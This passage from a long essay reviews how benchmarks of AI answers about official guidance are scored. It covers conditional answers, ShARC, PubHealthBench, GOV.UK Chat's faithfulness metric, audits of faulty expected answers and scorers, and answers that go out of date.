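| A: the four facts, with "apply online" | 0.60 |
| B: £40, proof of address, apply online | 0.20 |
| C: all six rules, with conditions | 0.33 |
| D: the three settled facts, then post with the benefit and online without it | 1.00 |
| F: the three settled facts, then online with the benefit and post without it | 1.00 |

D gets full marks for explaining both ways to apply. A loses marks for assuming that the asker gets no benefit. C does badly because it includes conditions the asker has already met, such as being under 18, and adds the £40 price. This scoring is harsh on C, but it rewards a model for using what the asker said.

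F's score is a more serious problem. F reverses the rule, but its conditions point to the same sentence as D's, and the format doesn't record whether the answer applies when the condition is met or when it isn't. Writing the conditions out in words would fix this. The stored fact would be "apply online if you don't get a disability benefit", and a judge could compare the reply's meaning with it. A benchmark for chatbots would need such a judge anyway.

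Sun and colleagues also created 325 questions by moving a condition into the asker's description of their situation. If the 17-year-old now mentions getting a disability benefit, the only correct instruction is to apply by post. Testing both versions of a question would show whether a model uses that fact or gives everyone both possible answers.

### Accepting a question as the answer

An adviser on the phone would probably ask the 17-year-old about the benefit before telling them how to apply. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduces ShARC, a dataset in which asking is sometimes the correct response. The model receives a short rule, a question, a description of the asker's situation and any earlier follow-up questions with their answers. It has to respond with "yes", "no", "irrelevant" (if the rule is unrelated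 to the question) or a follow-up question.

One person who works for an employer in Canada asks whether they must keep paying National Insurance, the contributions that fund British state benefits. The rule requires this only for the first 52 weeks abroad, so the correct response is to ask whether they have been working abroad for 52 weeks or less.

To build the dataset, annotators acting as advisers each read one of 948 rules and a deliberately vague question, then asked for a missing fact. A program answered "yes" or "no" at random, and the exchange continued until the annotator could answer the original question. Other annotators filled in the branches that the random answers had missed. Each rule then had a tree showing what to ask and what to conclude after each reply. At the piece rates that Saeidi and colleagues published, the dataset cost roughly $1,800.

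ShARC's scoring first checks whether the model chose the right kind of response. If the model should have asked a question, a measure called BLEU then compares the words and phrases in its question with those in the stored one. This is a poor way to score a question, because even when two annotators both chose to ask for more information, their questions scored only 0.58 against each other for phrases of up to four words, where identical wording scores 1. A judge that checks whether the model asked for the missing fact would be fairer. When two facts are missing, the judge could also accept a question about either one first, whereas ShARC's tree fixes the order.

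Asking follow-up questions can help people reach the right conclusion. In a small user study, people who read the rules themselves were right 68% of the time. Those who only answered follow-up questions were right 93% of the time and took less than half as long. But the study simulated an assistant that always asked the right questions, so these gains are the most that asking could achieve.

Every ShARC question has a yes-or-no answer, so "How do I get the pass?" doesn't fit the format directly. A benchmark could adapt the format by making the expected answer the three settled facts followed by a question. The formats would store the following about how to apply:

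| Format | Stored answer on how to apply |
|---|---|
| Bare expected answer | Apply online. |
| ConditionalQA, with the condition in words | Apply online if you don't get a disability benefit and by post if you do. |
| ShARC | Ask: "Do you get a disability benefit?" If no, apply online. If yes, apply by post. |

A benchmark that scores a single reply could accept either of the last two replies. Both let the 17-year-old know that the benefit matters, but the reply "apply online" does not. Asking has a clearer advantage when many facts are missing, because a reply that covers every combination soon becomes as long as the page.

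A model rewarded for asking questions might ask for something the asker has already said. ShARC tests for this by including descriptions that answer some of the follow-up questions, often indirectly. For example, "My girlfriend is having a baby by her ex" means that the answer to "Are you the baby's father?" is no. About half of the 100 descriptions that Saeidi and colleagues examined required this kind of inference. A judge would have to make the same inferences to recognise an unnecessary question, unless the benchmark lists the facts that each description neither states nor implies.

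### Giving the judge the expected answer and the source

In PubHealthBench, the UK Health Security Agency's test of what models know about British public health guidance, the judge sees an expected answer together with the text it came from. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, started with multiple-choice questions. They split government documents into sections and used a language model to find those that contained recommendations. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote two questions about each of these sections, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. After automatic filtering, the benchmark had 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

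Harris and colleagues dealt with conditions by putting them in the question. They told Llama to include all the relevant context, such as the disease, the group of people and the place. For example, one question is when to give the MenACWY vaccine, which protects against meningitis, to people who have already had the MenC vaccine at age 10 or over. The answer can be short and definite. The drawback is that a question without enough context to settle the answer counts as defective in this benchmark, although members of the public ask such questions all the time.

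Experts reviewed a random sample of 800 questions and found about 5.5% invalid or ambiguous (margin of error 4.1% to 7.3%). In most of these, one of the supposedly wrong options was as good as the right one. It is hard to judge which questions are invalid or ambiguous. In an earlier trial with 150 questions from a rougher version of the benchmark, two experts gave the same label 81% of the time, but their agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.39 out of 1.

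#### From multiple choice to free text

The best models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. People who weren't public health specialists scored 88% using a search engine, and were advised to spend no more than about two minutes on each question.

For the free-form test, Harris and colleagues took 760 of the reviewed questions and removed the options. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the model's reply, the expected answer, the source passage and five related passages from the guidance. It passes a reply that meets two requirements:

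- The reply agrees with the expected answer and leaves out none of its key details.
- Any further detail in the reply appears in one of the six passages.

Scores fell from 92% on multiple choice to 74% for o1, the best model, from 93% to 59% for GPT-4.5, and from 81% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the drop comes from removing the answer options, since a model can often recognise a right answer that it couldn't produce. The second requirement also makes the test stricter, because a reply can fail for including a true statement that isn't in the six passages.

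Harris and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B sort the failed replies into those that added information, omitted required points or contradicted the guidance. Omissions and contradictions were the main problems. Many of the o1 contradictions that the researchers read concerned timing. In one, o1 recommended four weeks of extra surveillance after a scabies outbreak, when the guidance called for twelve. On the MenACWY question, it invented a condition by recommending a gap of at least 12 months after the MenC vaccine, or four weeks for people at immediate risk. The guidance allows any interval.

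#### What the second text adds

This judge would score the travel pass replies differently from the judge in CitizenQuery-UK. Answer A passes, and answer B fails because it contradicts the expected answer on the price and leaves out the parent's signature. Answer C also passes, because it contains the four expected facts and its other two rules are on the page. Similarly, a model asked how to stop an ex-partner from getting a child's passport could include the warning about children already overseas without losing marks, provided the judge has the relevant passage.

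The judge still has to apply the page's conditions to any claim the expected answer doesn't cover. Suppose the travel pass page also offered free replacements to people over 60, and a model told the 17-year-old that replacements are free. A judge that only matches sentences would accept this because the detail appears on the page. But the expected answer covers the most important facts, so the judge has much less to work out than it would with only the page.

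The source doesn't necessarily help when the expected answer is wrong. The instructions require a reply to agree with both, so one that follows the source correctly can fail for contradicting the expected answer. A judge could instead report the conflict to the benchmark's designers, who could then correct the expected answer.

#### How reliable is the judge?

Harris and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, was more than 99% accurate at deciding whether a reply was correct across 10,517 test cases. They made these cases by inserting right or wrong answers from the multiple-choice options into a template that resembled a chatbot's reply.

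These constructed cases are much easier to judge than real replies. Each contains one complete answer that is either right or wrong, while a real reply may get the main point right, omit an exception and add three further recommendations. The cases don't test whether the judge detects the omission or checks the additions. If the judge was given the expected answer, as it is when scoring models, it could identify the correct cases by finding the same words in both texts, which a simple text search could also do.

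There is also some evidence from real replies. Harris and colleagues scored the models' answers again with Llama 3.3 70B, MedGemma 27B and Phi-4 14B as judges. Agreement between the four judges was 0.64 on Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Harris and colleagues describe this as high, but it allows for a lot of disagreement. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about 45% of replies passed. If the average pass rate across all four judges was similar, two judges picked at random would disagree about this share of the replies:

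(1 − 0.64) × 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.18

Whenever two judges disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the four judges must have been wrong about at least 9% of the replies on average. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on less than 1% of the constructed cases. It may be better than the average of the four, and all four may share mistakes that this calculation can't detect. Measuring how often the judges are wrong on real replies would require human verdicts on a sample of them, which Harris and colleagues don't report. The judges are old and fairly small, so a current model might do considerably better with the same instructions.

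### Essential and optional facts

A benchmark can have people pick out the facts relevant to each question instead of giving the judge the whole page. In FACTS Multimodal, a set of about 1,500 questions about images, Cheng and colleagues have human annotators list these facts and mark each one as essential or non-essential. The judge then checks separately whether the reply covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. A reply counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

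A reply can leave out an optional fact, but it fails if it contradicts one. For example, one request is for a description of a mural that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet. The model's reply covers all four essential facts, including the yellow letters that spell "HI", but it fails because it describes the artist's signature as white text in a corner of the mural. According to an optional fact, the signature is in black text underneath.

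Dividing facts into essential and optional suits conditional rules well. For the 17-year-old, the essential facts would be the free pass, the parent's signature, the proof of address and the instruction to apply online. The optional facts would be that adults pay £40 and that people with a disability benefit apply by post.

| Reply | Essential facts covered | Contradictions | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
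| A: the four facts | 4 of 4 | None | Yes |
| B: £40, proof of address, apply online | 2 of 4 | The price | No |
| C: all six rules, with conditions | 4 of 4 | None | Yes |
| F: the three settled facts, with the benefit rule reversed | 3 of 4 | How to apply | No |

C no longer loses marks for the two rules that apply to other people, because both are on the optional list. But the judge has to read the £40 price together with its exception, or it might report a contradiction.

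Somebody still has to decide which facts are essential. If the rule about disability benefits is essential, A fails for leaving it out. That would be reasonable if many of the people who ask get such a benefit, or if using the wrong process causes a long delay. The page alone isn't enough to decide this. For the passport question, the warning about children overseas is probably essential, because ignoring it could cause serious harm.

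The method is more lenient than PubHealthBench about invented details. If a model invents a £5 delivery charge for the pass, nothing on the list contradicts it, so the reply can still be accepted. PubHealthBench's judge would fail the reply because the charge isn't in the passages. A benchmark could add a third verdict for unsupported details, but it would then need the page as well as the list.

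#### How well the judge applies the list

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators, using macro-F1 as they did for FACTS Grounding.

| Verdict | Macro-F1 | Good replies wrongly failed | Bad replies wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the essential facts | 72.3 | 36% | 17% |
| Contains no contradiction | 78.2 | 18% | 22% |

The two judges chosen for FACTS Grounding compare a reply with a whole document, and they scored about 65. Narrower questions may be easier to judge, but the replies and subjects also differ.

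Requiring a reply to pass two verdicts compounds the judge's errors. If its mistakes on the two verdicts are independent, a reply that deserves to pass both will do so about 53% of the time (0.642 × 0.823). The highest accuracy of any model was 46.9%, which may be low largely because the judge failed good replies.

The separate verdicts are still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy (46.9% and 44.1%), but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (68% against 60%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (65% against 59%). F1@K would combine omissions and contradictions in one number.

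The coverage verdict needs a stricter threshold for official rules, and a reply should have to cover every essential fact when each one is a step in an application. Cheng and colleagues validated the verdict with a threshold of 0.5, meant to ensure that a reply covers most of the essential facts. A reply that tells the 17-year-old everything except that a parent must sign the form covers three of the four facts, so it would pass, and the asker would then send in an incomplete form.

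### How the UK government tests GOV.UK Chat

The team behind GOV.UK faces the same choice with its public chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. The chatbot searches the site's guidance for relevant passages, and a Claude model from Anthropic writes an answer based on them. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced the chatbot's release in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the chatbot. Three of them concern the content of an answer:

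- Groundedness: the answer strictly follows the gov.uk text that the search retrieved.
- Factual accuracy: every fact agrees with gov.uk.
- Factual completeness: the answer includes all necessary details.

The others are relevance (including whether the chatbot answers at all), reliability and reputational safety. Separating groundedness from accuracy is useful because the search can retrieve the wrong page, and an answer that follows that page is grounded but wrong for the person asking.

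The Government Digital Service tests its chatbot against both expected answers and source text. Its official transparency record, *DSIT*, describes unpublished sets of questions, each with an "ideal answer". The record also lists automatic scores for factual precision, factual recall and groundedness, and manual scores for accuracy and completeness. The team's testing software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, typically runs a question through part of the chatbot and compares the output with the expected output.

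#### What 90% accuracy means

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automatic tools assessed the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on gov.uk. Answers often failed because they dealt with only part of the question, so the figure measures completeness as well as truth. It is a stricter measure than the share of claims that gov.uk supports.

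The two figures are hard to compare because the team doesn't say whether they come from the same questions. It credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models. The 90% also can't be compared with CitizenQuery-UK's F1@K scores of around 0.8, because F1@K gives partial credit and the team's measure apparently doesn't.

The Government Digital Service doesn't specify which questions the 90% accuracy figure covers. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

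During the pilot on the website, some people received no answer because the chatbot couldn't interpret their question confidently, so the team let it ask clarifying questions, much as in ShARC. An automatic test that compares only the chatbot's first reply with an ideal answer would mark this improvement as a failure unless the ideal answer includes the clarifying question.

#### A faithfulness score that counts "don't know" as a pass

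The chatbot's public code shows how one of the automatic scores works. chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*, proposed a score that the team added to the software in January 2026. One language model carries out three steps:

1. It extracts facts from the gov.uk text that the chatbot used.
2. It extracts claims from the chatbot's answer.
3. It compares each claim with the facts and returns "yes", "no" or "idk" (for "I don't know").

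The score is the share of claims that don't get a "no". A claim the source never mentions gets an "idk", so it counts as faithful. This standard is much weaker than the team's definition of groundedness, which requires an answer to follow the retrieved text strictly.

In an early trial, the question was how to apply for a passport, but because of a bug the judge received no source text. It returned "idk" for every claim it assessed, and the answer scored a perfect 1.0. The score came with an explanation that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". A colleague later noticed the bug and suggested a fix. The score is still 1.0 by design if the model extracts no facts from the source.

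The team's publications don't connect this score to the 90% figure, and the team also uses other measures and human reviewers. On its own, the score wouldn't catch the wrong price for a travel pass. The judge compares the answer with the source text but isn't given the question, so the score can't account for the asker being 17. Answer B would score 1.0 because its £40 price is on the page.

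## How do expected answers and their scorers go wrong?

A mistake in a benchmark's expected answers or scoring program affects the results of every model the benchmark tests. Xiao and Cai audited nine public benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules and found both kinds of mistake. Some caused correct replies to fail, and others let wrong replies pass.

### How the audit worked

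Xiao and Cai picked benchmarks with public data or scoring code that give a model a policy, a question and the facts of a case. These include RuleArena, DeonticBench, ConditionalQA and ShARC. The researchers gave newer models short tax questions and problems about protecting property from creditors, taken from LegalBench and OpenExempt. PolicyGuardBench, WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany concern AI agents that work on websites or in simulated offices.

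A defect report had to specify the released version and whether the fault was in the policy text, the question, the expected answer or the scoring program. It also had to include a complete example, evidence of the cause, and an explanation of how the fault affected scoring. An expected answer was replaced only if the right one followed from what the model could see. Otherwise the case was left unresolved.

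Their counts are not error rates for whole benchmarks, because they checked some benchmarks much more closely than others. They recalculated all 300 of RuleArena's tax answers but closely read only 41 of the 2,623 ConditionalQA questions with public answers. They picked 24 of the 41 at regular intervals from the simplest type, yes-or-no questions with no conditions attached, and chose the other 17 as suspected errors or comparisons. A question they didn't flag could still have a wrong answer. Language models helped with the reading, and no tax or legal experts reviewed the findings.

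### A missing zero in a tax return

One line of the US tax form in RuleArena subtracts a person's tax credits from their tax. If the result is negative, the person must enter zero. The program that produced the expected answers did not change negative results to zero.

In one case, the tax was $7,102 and the credits were $8,192. The person's other taxes exceeded their payments by $703, so they owed $703:

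Correct: max(0, 7,102 − 8,192) + 703 = 703

Stored: (7,102 − 8,192) + 703 = −387

The stored answer was therefore a refund of $387, and a model that correctly answered $703 failed.

Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 expected answers. If the other 273 were right, a model that completed every return correctly would have scored 91% against the original answers. When Xiao and Cai rescored the same replies, the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B shrank from 14 cases to 4, and GPT6 Luna stayed first.

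Of the 61 replies that went from rejected to accepted, 48 explicitly applied the zero rule. One Haiku reply went from accepted to rejected. It had matched the original answer, a refund of $10,771, because a different step in its working added $2,243 to the refund, the same amount that the missing zero added.

The corrected answers could still contain errors. In all 300 cases, the program treats an entry missing from the supplied forms as zero, and in 21 cases it uses a rule about low earnings that the forms don't fully show. Xiao and Cai left both unchanged.

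A faulty program can also produce the right answer. In one DeonticBench case, Alice supports her father, Bob, and gets a $2,000 tax exemption for each of them. The benchmark's program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, so the total is still $4,000. The audit found faults in 20 of the 618 programs it screened, but every program produced an answer that the benchmark's scorer accepts. Anyone who translates official rules into a program for a benchmark, as Nair and colleagues did, would need to check the rules in the program as well as its answers.

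### An answer that ignores the question

The two ConditionalQA questions about a grievance meeting show how an expected answer can fit the page but not the question. According to the page, Lucy, the worker in both questions, may bring a colleague or a trade union representative. She may also bring a family member or an adviser from the charity Citizens Advice if her employer's HR procedure allows it.

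The first question asks who can come, and the expected answer correctly lists all four people, with the HR condition on the last two. The second asks who besides the colleague and the representative can come if HR policy allows it. The right answer is the family member and the adviser, with no conditions, but the expected answer again lists all four people and attaches the HR condition to the adviser.

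The table scores two replies to the second question using the rules Sun and colleagues designed for ConditionalQA, ignoring small differences in wording.

| Reply | Score for answers | Score for answers and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Family member and adviser, no conditions (right) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| All four people, HR condition on the last two (wrong) | 1.00 | 0.75 |

When conditions count toward the score, a model that ignores both the exclusion and the premise in Lucy's question scores three times as high as one that answers her question.

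### Two expected answers to one question

Two records in ShARC have the same text but different expected answers. In both, someone who lives in Minnesota and plans to study nursing asks whether they qualify for a benefit programme. The rule requires, among other things, that they are Native American, which they haven't mentioned. The expected answer in one record is to ask whether they are, and in the other it is "No".

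The second record has a hidden note that the person is not Native American, but the model never sees it. A model that gives the same reply to both records can match only one expected answer. Xiao and Cai didn't choose between the two answers, although asking seems the better reply to what the person wrote. They found only one other group of conflicting records in ShARC, with three records in the training data, and none among the 8,276 test records. But they compared only identical text, so they would have missed conflicts between records that word the same question differently.

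CitizenQuery-UK could have a similar problem. Qwen was given the persona's role when it wrote the expected answer, but the tested models are not. If the answer depends on a role the question doesn't mention, they can only guess.

Conflicting expected answers also lower the highest possible score. In PolicyGuardBench, models judge whether an agent broke a policy, and the stricter test set has 60 groups of identical questions with opposite expected answers. A model that always gives identical questions the same answer will be marked wrong on at least 61 of the 11,545 test questions.

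A question can also be impossible to settle from the supplied text because part of the policy is missing. One LegalBench question asks whether Alice owes $24,056 under a section of tax law, but the supplied text stops just before the tax rates. The expected answer, yes, is right under the full law, but a model can work it out only if it remembers the rates. A wrong reply therefore doesn't show that the model failed to apply the rule it was given. A page-based benchmark that gives its judge an extract instead of the whole page runs the same risk.

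### Faults in the scoring program

LegalBench's scorer for tax questions is meant to accept any amount within about 10% of the expected answer, but it deletes decimal points before reading the amount. When the expected answer was $259,487 and Gemma replied $259,487.13, the scorer read the reply as $25,948,713 and rejected it. It would also accept $2,594.87 for the same question, which is a hundred times too small.

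The formula has another fault. If p is the amount in the reply and r is the expected amount, the scorer accepts the reply when

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

If r is 0, p must be between 0.09 and 0.11. The scorer reads only whole numbers, so it rejects any reply to the four questions whose expected answer is zero. The table shows how many of each model's 96 replies the scorer accepted before and after Xiao and Cai fixed these faults.

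| Model | Original scorer | Decimal points kept | Zero answers also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 |

The corrections also moved Luna from first place to last; the other two had been tied behind it. Giving the scorer its own expected answers is an easy test that would have exposed the zero fault, since the scorer accepts only 92 of the 96, but not the decimal fault, because the expected answers are whole numbers.

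Other scorers check too little. In a task from TheAgentCompany, an agent must tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether it fits a $10,000 budget. The scorer checks only for the totals. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but all three budget decisions reversed, and the replies got full marks.

ConditionalQA's scorer leaves missing replies out of the average. A model that gets 284 of the 285 development set questions right scores 284/285 if it answers the last one wrong, but 100% if it submits nothing for it. Counting the newer models' missing replies as zero lowered Gemma's answer score from 58.0% to 47.2% and Luna's from 52.3% to 47.9%. Haiku had answered every question and stayed at 58.6%, so the original scorer made Gemma look almost as good as Haiku.

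### Cases that careful readers can't settle

Some suspected errors turned out to be false alarms. One ConditionalQA question asks whether a person can request permission to appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a court that reviews other tribunals' decisions, and the expected answer is an unconditional yes. Xiao and Cai kept this answer, even though the guidance sets deadlines and other requirements, because the question is about requesting permission, not getting it.

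In another case, Xiao and Cai rejected the expected answer but couldn't replace it. An employer announces 25 redundancies "without bothering to run a full consultation", and the question is whether it is acceptable not to hold one. The expected answer is yes. According to the guidance, employers should always consult staff, so an unconditional yes is unsupported. Xiao and Cai didn't change the answer to no, because the employer may have held a partial consultation, and some of the rules depend on timing and on facts about the workplace that the question doesn't give.

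Three AI models also read the 24 regularly spaced cases without seeing the expected answers. They disagreed about permission, procedure and missing facts, which are common difficulties on official pages.

Human experts have the same trouble with other material. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts and models reviewed the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A benchmark of official guidance could also mark questions as uncertain and leave them out of the main score. It should report how many it removed, because the remaining questions may be easier.

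### What wrong expected answers do to scores

Suppose that a share e of the expected answers is wrong. Let c be the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and s the share of the faulty questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark. If each reply simply passes or fails, then

Score = (1 − e)c + es

A model that is always right has c = 1 and s = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 5% of the expected answers are wrong, it scores 95%. A model that repeats all the benchmark's answers, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

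Adding questions narrows the margin of error, but it doesn't correct the score if the same share of expected answers is wrong. If 5% of the expected answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will still score about 95%. The margin of error on that score is about two percentage points with 500 questions and about half a point with 7,355, the number in the first part of CitizenQuery-UK.

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates how much wrong labels limit a model's score. After one person listened to 197 clips, the researchers estimated that 97.1% of the stored labels were right. A model that scored much higher than that would be agreeing with wrong labels. Their best model scored 86.1%, so wrong labels weren't yet the main limit on its score.

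F1@K usually lowers a correct model's score less, because an expected answer can be wrong about one fact and right about the rest. If the expected answer for the 17-year-old wrongly gave the price as £40, answer A would still have three of its four claims supported and score 0.75. If 5% of the expected answers had such a mistake, an always-right model would average about 0.99. That small drop can still hide a serious problem, because a reply with the same wrong price would score 1.00 on those questions.

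#### Can wrong answers change the ranking?

Mistakes in the expected answers can change how models rank if some models repeat those mistakes more often than others. Suppose one model gets 95% of the questions with correct expected answers right and never repeats the benchmark's mistakes, while another gets 90% right but repeats 80% of the mistakes. The second model will score higher if enough of the expected answers are wrong.

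| Share of expected answers that are wrong | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| 3% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

The second model overtakes the first when about 6% of the expected answers are wrong.

Correcting expected answers often changes models' scores more than their rankings. According to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Correcting the labels in two well-known image sets didn't change how models ranked. But some smaller models overtook larger ones when the share of previously mislabelled images in the test rose by five or six percentage points. The larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes in their training data.

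Errors in a benchmark can change scores a lot even if the ranking of models stays the same. Zhai and colleagues found that eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. They gained 30 to 40 points on items whose original question or answer was wrong.

### Models that share the generator's mistakes

s matters most when a model writes the expected answers, because other models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%.

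Kim and colleagues then replaced the correct answers with one model's answers. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as that model. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost marks for giving correct answers where that model was wrong.

The advantage is greatest for the generator itself. In *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote benchmarks for mathematics and language understanding. Models generally did better on their own benchmarks than their results on human-written ones would predict. Yuan and colleagues separately tested the effects of the questions' subject, their style and wrong expected answers. Wrong expected answers contributed the most, 67% of the total in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.

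A model can favour itself even without expected answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation and then judge the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first on average across four languages. Writing the test and judging it both contributed to the bias, and doing both produced more bias than writing the test alone. CitizenQuery-UK avoids this combination by using Qwen to write the answers and Llama to judge the replies.

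However, it does test Qwen3 32B, a model related to the one that wrote its expected answers. Qwen3 32B had the second-highest mean score of the eleven models when Majithia and colleagues gave them examples. Sharing mistakes with the generator could have raised its score, but a good model without that advantage could have scored as well. The evidence from multiple-choice tests may also not apply directly, because Qwen had the page when it wrote the expected answers and the tested models answer without it. Both could easily give the standard rule to somebody who qualifies for an exception, such as by telling a 17-year-old that the pass costs £40.

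Benchmark maintainers can look for this effect by correcting a sample of wrong expected answers and counting how often each model had agreed with the originals. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong answers they had detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suspect it had trained on related data or that its developers had tuned it to the benchmark, but the replies alone couldn't show which.

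### What a check of 100 answers can establish

If a share e of the answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong answers is (1 − e)^n. With n = 100 and e = 3%, that chance is about 5%, which is why the limit given earlier for a clean sample of 100 was 3% at 95% confidence. In general the limit is about 3/n, so a clean sample of 300 lowers it to 1% and a clean sample of 3,000 lowers it to 0.1%. At the $4 per answer assumed earlier, those samples would cost $1,200 and $12,000.

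If the reviewers find five wrong answers in 100, that would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake, but people can overlook an exception on a page of conditional rules just as a judge can. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong answers, finding no errors in a sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of 6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains the same rule for medical studies and advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report of none. Reviewers can also reject a correct answer. In *TamilEOT*, the listener misjudged three of the 197 clips.

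The three people who checked CitizenQuery-UK each reviewed the same 100 pairs twice. Repeating the reviews made them more likely to notice mistakes in those pairs, but added no information about the other 21,966. If the 600 reviews had each covered a different randomly chosen pair and found no mistakes, the upper limit on the share of pairs with mistakes would have been 0.5%, or 1% if reviewers noticed only half of the mistakes.

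Majithia and colleagues don't say how many errors the reviewers found, so even the 3% limit may not apply. They also revised Qwen's instructions during development. If they generated new answers after the review, the reviewed sample may not represent the published answers.

Checking every answer would help but might not remove all the errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an audit of Icelandic benchmarks. In one of them, IcelandicQA, people had checked and corrected questions and answers written by a language model. It still contained mistakes, though it was much better than another benchmark in which fewer than half of the sampled examples were error-free.

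#### Looking where models fail

Reviewers can use several models' answers to a test to decide which questions to check first. Land and Bikel analysed 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged questions on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the expected answer. A strong model, after comparing several other models' opinions, judged the expected answer wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. Some mistakes came from older benchmarks whose questions the newer ones reused.

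Questions that every model fails are also suspicious. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that 11.1% of the labels in a large image benchmark were wrong. Among the images that all 66 models got wrong, the figure was 61%. Researchers who build a difficult test by keeping only the questions that models fail may therefore be collecting questions whose expected answers are wrong. This risk also applies to DeonticBench's hard cases, despite its designers' manual checks.

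These methods don't replace a random sample. They don't measure the overall error rate, and they miss mistakes that the strong models share with the generator.

### Are a page-based judge's mistakes less harmful?

A judge that works from the source page also makes mistakes, but they can differ from one reply to the next. Suppose that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If a share p of a model's claims is correct, the judge accepts

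0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)

A model with 90% correct claims scores 86.5% and one with 80% scores 78%, so the better model stays ahead. Adding questions doesn't remove the error in these scores either, but people can correct the scores if they check enough of the judge's verdicts to measure both of its error rates.

This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. But it may give higher scores to replies in its own style or grade long replies more leniently. It may also misread a condition the same way each time, which has the same effect as a wrong expected answer.

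Rerunning the judge on the same replies will reveal some inconsistent verdicts, but not the mistakes it makes every time. Rerunning a program doesn't reveal its consistent mistakes either. When Xiao and Cai reran the code that had produced OpenExempt's intermediate answers, it reproduced all the published amounts, including those that conflicted with the benchmark's final answers. They found the conflicts by comparing the two sets of answers.

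## What happens when the page changes?

An expected answer that was right when a benchmark came out becomes wrong if the rule behind it changes. Majithia and colleagues acknowledge that CitizenQuery-UK will be outdated "almost immediately after release" because gov.uk changes constantly.

Suppose the travel pass stops being free for under-18s and now costs them £10. The other rules stay the same, including the need for a parent's signature. Answer A told the 17-year-old that the pass is free, which is now wrong. A new reply, answer G, gives the £10 price and the same three other facts. Each reply makes four claims and K is 4, so within each reply precision, recall and F1@K are equal to each other.

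| Checked against | A: old price | G: new price |
|---|---|---|
| The expected answer from before the change | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| An updated expected answer | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| The live page, with its conditions applied | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Web search, accepting whatever any result supports | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When scored against the old expected answer, G loses marks even though it is correct. A web search can return both the new page and old copies of the rule on other sites, so a lenient judge accepts either price.

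Scoring against the live page gives the right scores, but they aren't comparable over time. Answer A would have scored 1.00 the week before the change and 0.75 the week after, so a new model could rank below an older one that gave the same reply. Researchers could test every model again on the same day, but only while companies still offer the older ones. A snapshot, or dated copy of the page, lets researchers score every model against the same rules, but it goes out of date just as a stored answer does.

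### How many expected answers are out of date?

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular factuality benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. One was which country is the world's most populous. The stored answer is China, but the right answer is now India.

The researchers then searched Wikipedia and the wider web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for current answers, and a judge compared these with the stored ones. The last column below is the product of the two published shares.

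| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Of those, outdated | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
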